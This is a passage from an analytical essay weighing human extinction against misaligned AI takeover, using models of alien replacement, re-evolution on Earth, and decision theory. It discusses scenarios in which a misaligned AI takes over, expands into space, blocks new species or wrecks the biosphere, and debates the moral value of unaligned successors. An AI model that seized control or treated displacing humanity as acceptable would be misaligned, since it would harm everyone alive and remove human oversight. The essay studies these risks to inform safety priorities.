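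On this reasoning, the expected loss is almost proportional to the chance that we are alone. Cook's estimates of that chance for the observable universe range from below 0.1% to 95%, depending mainly on the anthropic rule used. These estimates would give an expected loss between about 0.016 and 0.95.

Counting linked decisions can reverse the result. Suppose the cosmos is far larger than our reachable universe, and people elsewhere in exactly our position make the same choices we do. If the crowded case has 1,000 times as many of these civilisations as the lonely case, its contribution rises from 0.0105 to 10.5, and the lonely case accounts for only about 3% of the total. The two cases contribute equally when the crowded case has about 29 times as many.

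People who reason this way should act mostly as if there are other civilisations nearby. In that case, the long-run loss from each civilisation's extinction is only 30% of what that civilisation would have created.

### Riché's estimate of the recovered share

Riché used this weighting to estimate the recovered share, relying on earlier work rather than a new simulation. The conservative figure of 64% comes from Finnveden's detailed results, in which 36% of humanity's space would otherwise have stayed empty. The best guess of 84% comes from Cook's model. Riché measured areas on one of Cook's graphs and found that about 16% of the resources would go unused if humanity never expanded.

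If others arrive billions of years later than humanity would have, some stars will have burned out by then. Riché roughly estimates that this would waste about 6% of the resources on average, which lowers the best guess to 79%.

The conclusion doesn't hold under purely causal decision theory, which says people should count only what their own choice causes. Under that theory, distant copies of us don't make crowded universes more important, so only the original probabilities matter. Riché estimates that the recovered share would be at most about 1% with Finnveden's prior and 50% with Cook's. The figure for Finnveden's prior is so low because that prior was designed to make life very rare.

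Causal decision theory does not lead everyone to this result. Someone who accepts SIA already thinks crowded universes are much more probable, and so expects other civilizations to take humanity's place even without treating any decisions as linked. Riché's low figures apply to people who reject both SIA and linked decisions.

Riché suggests that people who are unsure which decision theory is right may still end up following the one that counts copies. In an enormous universe there could be so many copies that even a small chance of being linked to them would outweigh everything else. Riché admits that this argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that we can add up the stakes under different decision theories on a single scale, and it would have people act on a theory they think is almost certainly wrong.

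It also matters which civilisations' choices are linked to ours. Riché's estimates count only exact copies, which would almost always be far beyond our reach, so our neighbours could still expand if we died out. But if our choices are also linked to those of neighbours who reason like us, a decision that led to our extinction would tend to coincide with their extinction, and they could not expand in our place. Riché expects wider links to raise the estimate above 84%, but that figure describes humanity failing alone. If whole groups of neighbours fail together, the recovered share could be much lower.

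Even if Riché's best guess is right, the long-run loss for a given share of space falls by a factor of only about six. Humanity's share would also be smaller in a crowded universe, which reduces the loss further, but Finnveden notes that a factor of 20 is small compared with the uncertainty about how large the future could be. Losing 1.5% of the reachable universe would still mean losing about 300 million galaxies. The share that other civilizations would recover matters more when comparing extinction with other threats to the long-term future, because a threat that leaves humanity with poor values may not leave them the same space to fill.

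### Would Earth produce another technological species?

Besides aliens, a new technological species from Earth could replace humanity. Earth may remain suitable for animals for about another billion years, and such a species could evolve in that time. How likely this is depends on which hard steps evolution would have to repeat.

The table uses five hard steps (life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, complex many-celled life and humans), each taking 75 billion years on average. That average comes from the best-fitting scenario in Cook's model and is not a measurement.

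| What survives on Earth | Steps to repeat | Chance of success within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 1.3% |
| Complex cells, but no complex many-celled life | 2 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Bacteria, including those that release oxygen | 3 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Nothing | 5 | 1 in 285 billion |

The environmental account implies much better odds. If human-like intelligence was an easy step that took 400 million years on average once there was enough oxygen, the chance of another technological species within a billion years would be about 92%, close to MacAskill's 90%. The date of humanity's arrival fits an easy last step only slightly better than a hard one, so we can't tell from it whether 1% or 92% is nearer the truth.

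Evolution would also have a head start, because today's animals have much larger brains than animals did 400 million years ago. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports the journalist Alan Weisman's suggestion that baboons might have a reasonable chance. Like our ancestors, they adapted to life in the savanna as Africa's forests shrank. But larger brains help only if brain size was the main obstacle. If the hard step was symbolic language, baboons might be little closer to it than other mammals.

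Intelligence can be rare in the universe and still be easy to replace on Earth. If the origin of life was so unlikely that it happened only here, but every later step was easy, humanity would be alone in the reachable universe. Yet if humanity died out and other animals survived, another intelligent species would probably evolve. Using the same 400-million-year average, a replacement that evolved in time would take a mean of about 300 million years to arrive. By then, about 6% of the galaxies now reachable would be out of range.

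If the last step was the hard one, silent extinction would probably leave the region permanently empty. Evidence that intelligence is rare therefore raises the stakes of human extinction most when it suggests that the later steps were hard. Evidence that the early steps were hard mainly raises the stakes of destroying the biosphere.

A delay before another intelligent species replaces us matters more if other civilisations are nearby. Tabarrok suggests that another primate or the octopus might replace us, and that even a delay of 10 million years would make little difference. In an empty region, that delay would put only about 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach. In a crowded one, expanding civilisations might arrive within a few hundred million years and take the space before a slower replacement was ready to expand.

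The new species would also have to survive its own technology. If half of such species destroyed themselves before expanding, a 92% chance of replacement would give only a 46% chance of expansion from Earth. The new species' risk of destroying itself might be closely linked to ours. If AI killed humanity because safe AI is extremely hard to build, the next species would face the same difficulty.

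A species that replaced us might not share our values either. Of the species Tomasik imagines taking our place, bonobos might be more compassionate than humans, but chimpanzees and killer whales might be much less so. The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out that any species capable of settling space would have to cooperate well. Tomasik replied that it could do so through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty within groups but not to outsiders.

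### What the AI leaves behind

The cause of extinction affects all these chances. If AI helped somebody release a virus that killed only humans, and no machines could maintain themselves afterwards, animals would have as good a chance of replacing us as after any other plague that wiped out humans.

If a successor AI survived but stayed on Earth, it could stop any new species from becoming a rival. The chance of Earth producing another replacement for humanity would then be close to zero for as long as the AI lasted. If the AI broke down after a million years and the biosphere had survived, evolution would have lost only about a thousandth of the time available.

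An AI that ruined the biosphere before breaking down would do more lasting harm. For example, its industry might overheat the planet and kill all complex multicellular life. In the table, this would reduce the chance of replacement from 1.3% to 1 in 11,000. Under the environmental account, the chance could still be high if oxygen levels and temperatures recovered soon enough.

AI extinction could therefore be worse for the long-term future than extinction from another cause, even if nothing from Earth ever spread beyond it. How much worse depends on how easily intelligence would evolve again. If the last step takes 75 billion years on average, wiping out the other animals lowers the chance that another intelligent species replaces us by only about one percentage point. If the last step was easy, the survival of other animals could be the main reason to expect a replacement.

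### What rarity leaves unchanged

Human extinction this year would kill more than 8 billion people, however rare intelligent life is elsewhere. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would save more than 80 million lives on average. For people who care mainly about those deaths, estimates of the number of aliens make almost no difference to how much weight extinction risk deserves.

Some ethical views give little weight to the lives that extinction would prevent. Thorstad (2023) lists several in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One is that creating happy people is not good in itself, so their absence is no loss. Others are that people in the far future should count for less, that duties such as repairing past injustices should come first, and that tiny chances of enormous benefits should not dominate our choices.

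Views of the first kind hold no matter how many galaxies are at stake. A view that merely gives future people less weight may not hold, unless that weight is small enough to offset their huge numbers. Common Dreams also mentions the philosopher Phil Torres's concern about judging today's problems by their effect on humanity's long-term survival. An empty universe would strengthen this concern because it would make other problems look smaller by comparison.

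A limit on how good the future can be would have a different effect. Forethought describes a society with 100 billion happy, free people alive at any time, little suffering and a thriving natural world. Many people would feel that this achieves much of what a perfect future could, and few would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

If there is such a limit on the value humanity can add, 300 million galaxies could be almost as good as 20 billion, so being alone would hardly raise the stakes. If the limit instead applies to the total value in the cosmos, distant civilisations may already have nearly reached it, in which case humanity's extinction would make little difference even if its own region stayed empty. Forethought discusses these views but does not think they justify focusing only on existential risk.

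### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Thorstad also accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives make the world better, but he challenges the usual estimates of how many future lives are at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

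Thorstad first objects that this treats survival for a billion years as a single event. A billion years is 10 million centuries, and to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. People today can reduce the risk in their own century but probably have little influence on it in most later ones.

The second objection concerns background risk, which is the danger of extinction from other causes. If the total risk is *r* in every century, and people reduce this century's risk by an amount *f*, they add an average of

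*f* ÷ *r*

centuries to humanity's future. At a risk of 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.05 centuries, or 5 years. At 1% per century, the same reduction would remove this century's risk entirely, but would still add only 100 years.

High estimates of AI risk can therefore lower the long-term value of preventing extinction. If a 10% risk returned every decade, about 65% of civilisations would die out each century, and hardly any would last long enough to reach other galaxies. In the loss formula, *S* would be tiny even if humanity had no neighbours. But a high risk today does not have this effect if humanity has to survive the danger from AI only once.

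Long-term estimates therefore depend on whether the danger will pass. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching a state in which extinction is almost impossible. Finnveden's model similarly assumes that civilisations cannot die out once they have begun to spread between galaxies. Even a 1% chance of reaching such a state and then using the whole reachable universe would give an average of 200 million galaxies.

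This reply is strong for someone willing to multiply small probabilities by enormous values, but it won't persuade people who refuse to base decisions on such gambles. The 1% is also a guess about technology and politics over many centuries, and the history of life doesn't help us estimate it.

Thorstad's third objection is that estimates of future lives usually assume humanity will fill whatever space it can. Birth rates in most developed countries are already too low to keep the population steady. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the trend, because their birth rates are falling too, and children don't always share their parents' wish for a large family.

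Even in an optimistic model of space settlement, humanity would reach far fewer galaxies if people moved only when their planets became crowded. Thorstad supposes that each colony takes 1,000 years to become crowded and then sends settlers about five light years to the next star. Humanity would then spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light. If it kept up that average speed between galaxies as well, it would reach about 2,500 galaxies instead of 20 billion.

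These projections concern biological humans, and Thorstad leaves out digital people. Self-copying machines could spread before a planet filled up, and even a shrinking population could launch them. The projections are therefore better evidence about the number of future humans than about how much of space a civilisation from Earth would use.

Thorstad's corrections lower the estimated long-run loss whether or not humanity is alone, but they do not change the number of people who would die in the catastrophe itself. If the corrections are large enough, those deaths become the main reason to prevent extinction from AI, and the rarity of intelligence hardly affects how much weight the risk deserves.

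## How much does it matter whether a successor AI is aligned?

If humanity went extinct and no successor expanded from Earth, other civilisations might settle the galaxies that humanity would have used. If a successor AI did expand from Earth, it would take those galaxies. How bad losing control to AI would be in the long run therefore depends on what the AI would do with the galaxies and what the other civilisations would have done with them.

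An AI is aligned if it pursues goals that its makers would accept. With an aligned successor, humanity keeps its influence over the long-term future, even if machines do all the travelling and make most of the decisions.

### Three futures for the same galaxies

Take the share of the reachable universe that a civilisation from Earth would use, and let 1 be the value humanity would create there with aligned AI. A misaligned AI would create some other amount, *W*, with the same resources. If nothing expands from Earth, others use a fraction *R* of those resources and create *V* per unit, which comes to *R* × *V*. Misaligned expansion is worse for the long-term future than silent extinction when

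*W* < *R* × *V*.

The table assumes that any neighbours would recover 70% of the share and use it as well as humanity would.

| Outcome | Empty region | Populated region |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | 1 | 1 |
| Misaligned expansion, with a quarter of the value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Misaligned expansion, with no value | 0 | 0 |
| No expansion | 0 | 0.7 |

In an empty region, an AI that creates nothing of value is exactly as bad as silent extinction, and an AI that creates a little is better. In a populated region, even the AI that creates a quarter as much as humanity is worse than silent extinction, because it keeps out neighbours who would have done more. (The table leaves out people alive today. Silent extinction kills all of them, whereas some might survive a takeover.)

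If neighbours leave only 5% of the region for anyone from Earth, the loss from takeover by a worthless AI is 0.05 of what humanity could have created alone, and the loss from silent extinction is 0.015. In an empty region, both losses are 1. Neighbours therefore reduce the loss from takeover by a factor of 20 and the loss from extinction by a factor of about 67.

How much a successor AI's alignment matters depends on the weight given to the crowded case. With a 30% chance that humanity is alone, the expected loss is about 0.31 from silent extinction and 0.335 from a worthless AI that expands. These differ by only 8% because most of each loss comes from the lonely case, where the two outcomes are equally bad. But if people count linked decisions, and the crowded case has 1,000 times as many civilisations in our position, the expected loss from the expanding AI is more than three times the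 loss from extinction. The self-indication assumption (SIA) has a similar effect, because it makes the crowded case nearly certain.

After silent extinction, a new species from Earth might also settle an otherwise empty region. With a 92% chance of replacement and 6% of the galaxies lost during the wait, *R* would be about 0.86. A worthless AI that prevented this would then be worse than silent extinction.

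The ranking can also reverse. If the neighbours would do as much harm as humanity would do good, a worthless AI that kept them out would be better than extinction. And *W* could be negative, because an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to direct them. That outcome would be worse than silent extinction even if there were no neighbours.

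### Riché's model of priorities

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) combines two claims: other civilisations will eventually take most of the resources humanity would have used, and they will create about as much value with each unit as humanity would. If both are true, the long-term future depends little on whether a civilisation from Earth expands, but a great deal on what kind of civilisation it is.

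In March 2025 Riché built a simple model of what this implies for people choosing what to work on. The model assigns a value of 1 to aligned expansion and 0 to misaligned expansion. It assumes that if nothing expands from Earth, other civilisations replace 75% of the value that an expanding civilisation from Earth would have created on average. Riché calculated this figure by multiplying a recovered share of 84%, taken from Cook's model, by a value per unit of 90%.

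In the more optimistic of two scenarios, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. An aligned civilisation always expands, and a misaligned AI expands half the time. The chances are therefore 50% for aligned expansion, 25% for misaligned expansion and 25% for no expansion. Two thirds of the civilisations that might expand from Earth are aligned, so their average value is 0.67. If nothing expands from Earth, other civilisations replace 75% of this value, so that outcome is worth 0.5.

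The next table shows how much value people gain per unit of probability they move. For example, a figure of 0.5 means that moving one percentage point of probability adds 0.5% of the value of aligned expansion.

| Change | Others replace nothing | Others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion becomes likelier, with the same mix of aligned and misaligned | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays home or dies out instead of expanding | 0 | 0.5 |
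| An expanding civilisation is aligned instead of misaligned | 1 | 1 |

Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic belongs in the first row because it makes expansion more likely without making AI safer. The long-run value of preventing them falls by three quarters. By Riché's count, the funder Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from AI, so a change this large could affect budgets. But preventing a pandemic also saves people alive today, a benefit the model does not include.

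Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding is worthless without neighbours, but with them it is three times as valuable as making expansion more likely. Alignment is the most valuable change in both cases, so neighbours affect only how the other two rank.

Riché suggests a way to keep a misaligned AI from expanding into space. Throughout an AI's development, developers could train it towards goals they would want it to have if alignment failed, such as caring little about the distant future. If alignment succeeded, they could replace those goals later. But a takeover would be evidence that training had given people little control over the AI's goals. Lukas Finnveden has made this point against the hope that a misaligned AI would be kind because its developers had trained it to be. As of late 2026, alignment training often fails to carry over to situations unlike those it covered.

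Riché also considers whether some AI safety work could do long-run harm. An early misaligned AI might be able to kill everyone but unable to run factories afterwards. Stopping it would prevent a silent extinction, but a more capable AI might later take over and expand. Riché thinks this risk is unlikely to make such work harmful overall, because stopping the early AI would save everyone alive and give researchers more time to work on alignment, possibly with the controlled AI's help.

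The model assumes that the same effort moves each probability equally far. Riché also tried a version in which probabilities become harder to change as they approach 0 or 1. In the case with neighbours, this version gave scores of 0.22 for alignment, 0.12 for keeping a misaligned AI at home and 0.03 for making expansion more likely. The ranking is the same, but the adjustment is a mathematical convention and doesn't show how hard each kind of work is in practice.

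The 50% chance that a misaligned AI fails to expand is another guess. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, Fin Moorhouse struggled to think of an AI catastrophe that would leave no surviving AI. If a misaligned AI always expanded by default, the value of stopping it would fall from 0.5 to 0.38, still well above the value of making expansion likelier, which would be about 0.13.

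### If aliens are better or worse at alignment

The most important assumption is that aliens align their AIs as often as we do. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, humanity has a 1% chance of success, so about 2% of the civilisations that might expand from Earth are aligned. The model gives alien civilisations the same poor average, so the outcome in which nothing expands from Earth is worth only 0.015, and preventing a misaligned AI from expanding achieves almost nothing.

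This makes sense if alignment is hard for everyone, but less so if humanity's odds are poor because of something particular to humans, such as companies racing each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is very pessimistic about humanity's chances, guessed in 2022 that only a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, though he admitted he had little argument for the number. Some species might be smarter or better coordinated than humans, and one with a hive mind might have no need to rush.

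Separating the two success rates changes the results. The table keeps Riché's figure of 75% for the share of value that others replace when they are as likely to be aligned as we are.

| Alien expanders that are aligned | Value of making expansion likelier, if two thirds of ours are aligned | The same, if 2% of ours are aligned | Value of keeping a misaligned AI at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0 |
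| One third | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | 0.17 | −0.48 | 0.5 |
| All | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.75 |

A negative figure means that expansion from Earth would, on average, displace civilisations that would have done better. This happens when the aligned share of Earth's possible expanders is less than three quarters of the aligned share among aliens. Combining a 1% chance of success for humanity with Soares's guess about aliens gives the third row, where making expansion more likely does a lot of long-run harm.

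The figures do not show that such a person should welcome human extinction. They ignore everyone alive today, and raising the odds of alignment has a value of 1 in every row. They also apply only where alien neighbours are likely to settle the space we would have used. Under purely causal decision theory, and with a prior that makes life very rare, Riché's recovered share falls to about 1%. The value of keeping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth is then below 0.01, even if every alien civilisation is aligned.

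### Would aliens do as well as humanity?

Even aliens who aligned their AI would pursue their own goals, not humanity's. Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity, and the 90% in the model is deliberately cautious. Riché's reasons are that the far future is uncertain and that similar selection pressures may push all expanding civilisations towards similar behaviour.

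Riché's 50% range for the ratio is 0.90 to 1.05, but the 80% range is 0.25 to 2. With a recovered share of 84%, that wider range means the value of leaving the space to others could be from about 0.2 to 1.7. If it is 0.2, an AI a quarter as good as humanity would be slightly better than silent extinction. If it is 1.7, even aligned human expansion would be worse than leaving the space to others.

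In Tremlett's symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John called the claim of similar value implausible, arguing that people can steer only humanity's future and that the best futures may be far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the claim is about what we should expect from each civilisation on average, not how much anyone can change it.

William MacAskill's objection in the same debate answers this reply. Suppose the future from Earth has value V, and a great effort by everyone could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. MacAskill thinks it would be arbitrary to assume V, rather than V+ or V−, for a typical alien civilisation. He thinks we should instead compare our prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random. If people can change the value of the future, our prospects may well be quite a bit better or worse.

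Riché answered that the three values probably differ by less than 1%, at least until people understand the effects of their actions much better, for instance when they are choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Riché's own model, in which aligned expansion is worth 1 and misaligned expansion is worth 0. One person's work might well have too small an effect to matter here, but if humanity's combined work raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, it would raise the value of the future by far more than 1%.

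MacAskill's objection means that the comparison should use what we know about how humanity is handling AI. It does not show that aliens would do worse. Alien civilisations presumably also include individuals trying to improve their own futures, and a random civilisation's prospects already reflect those efforts. MacAskill accepted part of Riché's conclusion, and said that the chance of aliens replacing us had long been a reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction. But he thought it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

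Soares expects a much larger gap between humans and aliens. He ranks a future in which humans have the help of friendly superintelligence first, and one in which humans never build it second. Control by a random alien species that had solved alignment comes third, and control by a misaligned AI built by humans comes last. He thinks alien control would probably be better than an empty region, but orders of magnitude worse than control by unaided humans.

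Soares gives two main reasons. Many advanced aliens might not be conscious, and he puts the chance that most of them are conscious at only about one in three or four. Human concern for strangers may also have depended on an unusual history, in which our ancestors needed people outside their families but could not work out exactly whom it would benefit them to help. He warns against destroying ourselves in the hope that aliens would settle our region.

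If aliens would create only a hundredth as much value as humanity, keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space would be worth less than 0.01 in Riché's optimistic scenario. Extinction and a worthless takeover would then be almost equally bad, even in a universe with many alien civilisations. Soares called his numbers rough and unstable. Neither his estimate nor Riché's has much evidence behind it, because we have no alien civilisations to study.

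### What would a misaligned AI be worth?

Riché chose zero as a middle position between people who expect a misaligned AI to create some value and people who expect it to do harm. Many people think of AIs as humanity's children and would be happy for them to flourish in their own way, but in 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo could spread across the universe in pursuit of something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

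When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but he said further thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%. If misaligned AIs everywhere created 25% as much value as aligned civilisations, the value of keeping our misaligned AI at home in Riché's optimistic scenario would fall from 0.5 to 0.31. If they created two thirds as much, it would fall to zero.

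Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. In an empty region, the AI would have to be at least 90% as good as an aligned one to qualify. In a populated region where others would replace 70% of the value, extinction would lose less, so the AI would have to be at least 97% as good, and one that qualified in an empty region might not qualify there.

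Christiano thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors. For example, people could simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation much like ours, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If we would want to be given control in its position, the golden rule suggests that we should be willing to give it control. Today's developers do not build AI this way, so the example shows only that a good unaligned successor is possible. Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because people who kept control could think for longer and hand it over later if they chose. He also worried that companies would make AIs that were very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

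In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people who believe unaligned AI would create less value must show this rather than assume it. He suspects that many of them are picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Two better arguments for their view are that AIs might not be conscious, and that they might care less than humans about creating conscious beings. Barnett replies to the second that few humans seem strongly motivated to increase total happiness either, so AIs might do as well or better.

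We don't know whether AIs could have experiences, though MacAskill gave at least an 80% chance that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AIs could have experiences, it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous AIs and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration.

A critic replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects most of the future's value to come from people who deliberately use resources to do good, rather than from ordinary economic activity. For example, if 1% of humanity's resources went to such projects, and each unit did 1,000 times as much good there as elsewhere, the projects would create about 91% of the total value. An AI civilisation with an equally good economy but no altruists would then be worth about 9% as much as the human one. The critic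 granted that this was not a clear and strong case against unaligned AI. The argument also depends on whether AIs would have altruists of their own.

People also disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be stranger than an alien. Soares expects evolved minds to have more in common with us than minds produced by machine learning, because similar pressures shaped both. One participant in the wider debate thought it very unlikely that AIs would be further from our values than aliens, who might also redesign themselves and build their own AIs. Current AI systems learn largely from human writing, which supports the second view, but a system can understand human values without sharing them. Researchers can at least study AI systems directly, while they have no aliens to examine.

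### Alignment with whom?

Alignment does not guarantee a good future either. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguishes getting AIs to do what people want from bringing about a morally good outcome. An AI could be aligned with a cruel dictator, and its expansion might then be worse than that of an AI whose goals nobody chose.

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing the risk would raise the future's expected value by 2% of the best feasible value, and making the surviving future twice as good would raise it by 8%.

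On these figures, a typical aligned future is worth 1, the best feasible future is worth 10, and a future controlled by a worthless AI is worth 0. Going from a typical aligned future to the best one would therefore add nine times as much value as going from a worthless future to a typical aligned one. Alignment still matters, because people who lose control to an AI can no longer improve the future themselves. But these figures make the wisdom and intentions of whoever controls the AI at least as important.

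MacAskill also thinks such work is far more neglected than preventing extinction. The US government values saving one life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Hardly anyone would pay to make a misaligned AI's future somewhat better, so early efforts might achieve a lot. Other participants in Tremlett's symposium doubted that a figure meant for small risks could measure the value of avoiding extinction, but their objection concerns the size of the sum, not how neglected such work is.

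### Meeting the neighbours

If a civilisation from Earth does meet others, it will probably be hundreds of millions of years from now. Cook considers the meeting now, in the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, because people may soon hand control of the future to an AI and permanently fix some of its features. These could include its values, how it makes decisions and the commitments it has made. AIs would probably control the neighbouring civilisations too.

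Soares expects such encounters to be mostly peaceful, even with aliens who would gladly kill us if they could. Both sides would have reached the limits of technology, and neither could easily destroy a rival that held many galaxies. Each would get more of what it wanted by trading than by fighting a long war.

But this assumes that both sides are free to bargain. Suppose two AIs had each committed, before they met, never to accept less than 60% of any disputed region. No division could satisfy both, so they might fight even though each would have preferred half the region to a war. Cook cites Jesse Clifton's 2020 work on designing AI systems that avoid such failures of cooperation.

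Cook's simple model of conflict shows how much civilisations could lose by fighting. In one scenario, a civilisation would peacefully hold 31% of its reachable universe, about half of the 63% it could have held with no neighbours. Suppose others hold the rest of that universe and everybody fights for everything. If a civilisation's chance of winning equals its share of the space, this one has a 31% chance of getting the 63% and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected share falls from 31% to about 20%, because the winner cannot reach all the space that the losers give up.

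Trade could have the opposite effect. Cook imagines that a civilisation can trade with its neighbours so that they create things it values. In one version, worthwhile trades are available across 37% of the neighbours' space, and trades that return at least twice what the civilisation gives up are available across 14%. In a more generous version, the figures are 90% and 82%. An aligned AI that held 5% of a region could promote human values far beyond its borders, but a misaligned AI could use the same trades to get more of whatever it wanted.

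An AI's goals also matter outside the space it controls, because it can trade or fight with its neighbours. If an AI that created nothing of value took 5% of the region and started a war that ruined another 5%, the loss would double, assuming the neighbours would have used their space as well as humanity would have. An aligned AI could also start such a war if its makers had locked in a reckless bargaining strategy along with goals they approved of.
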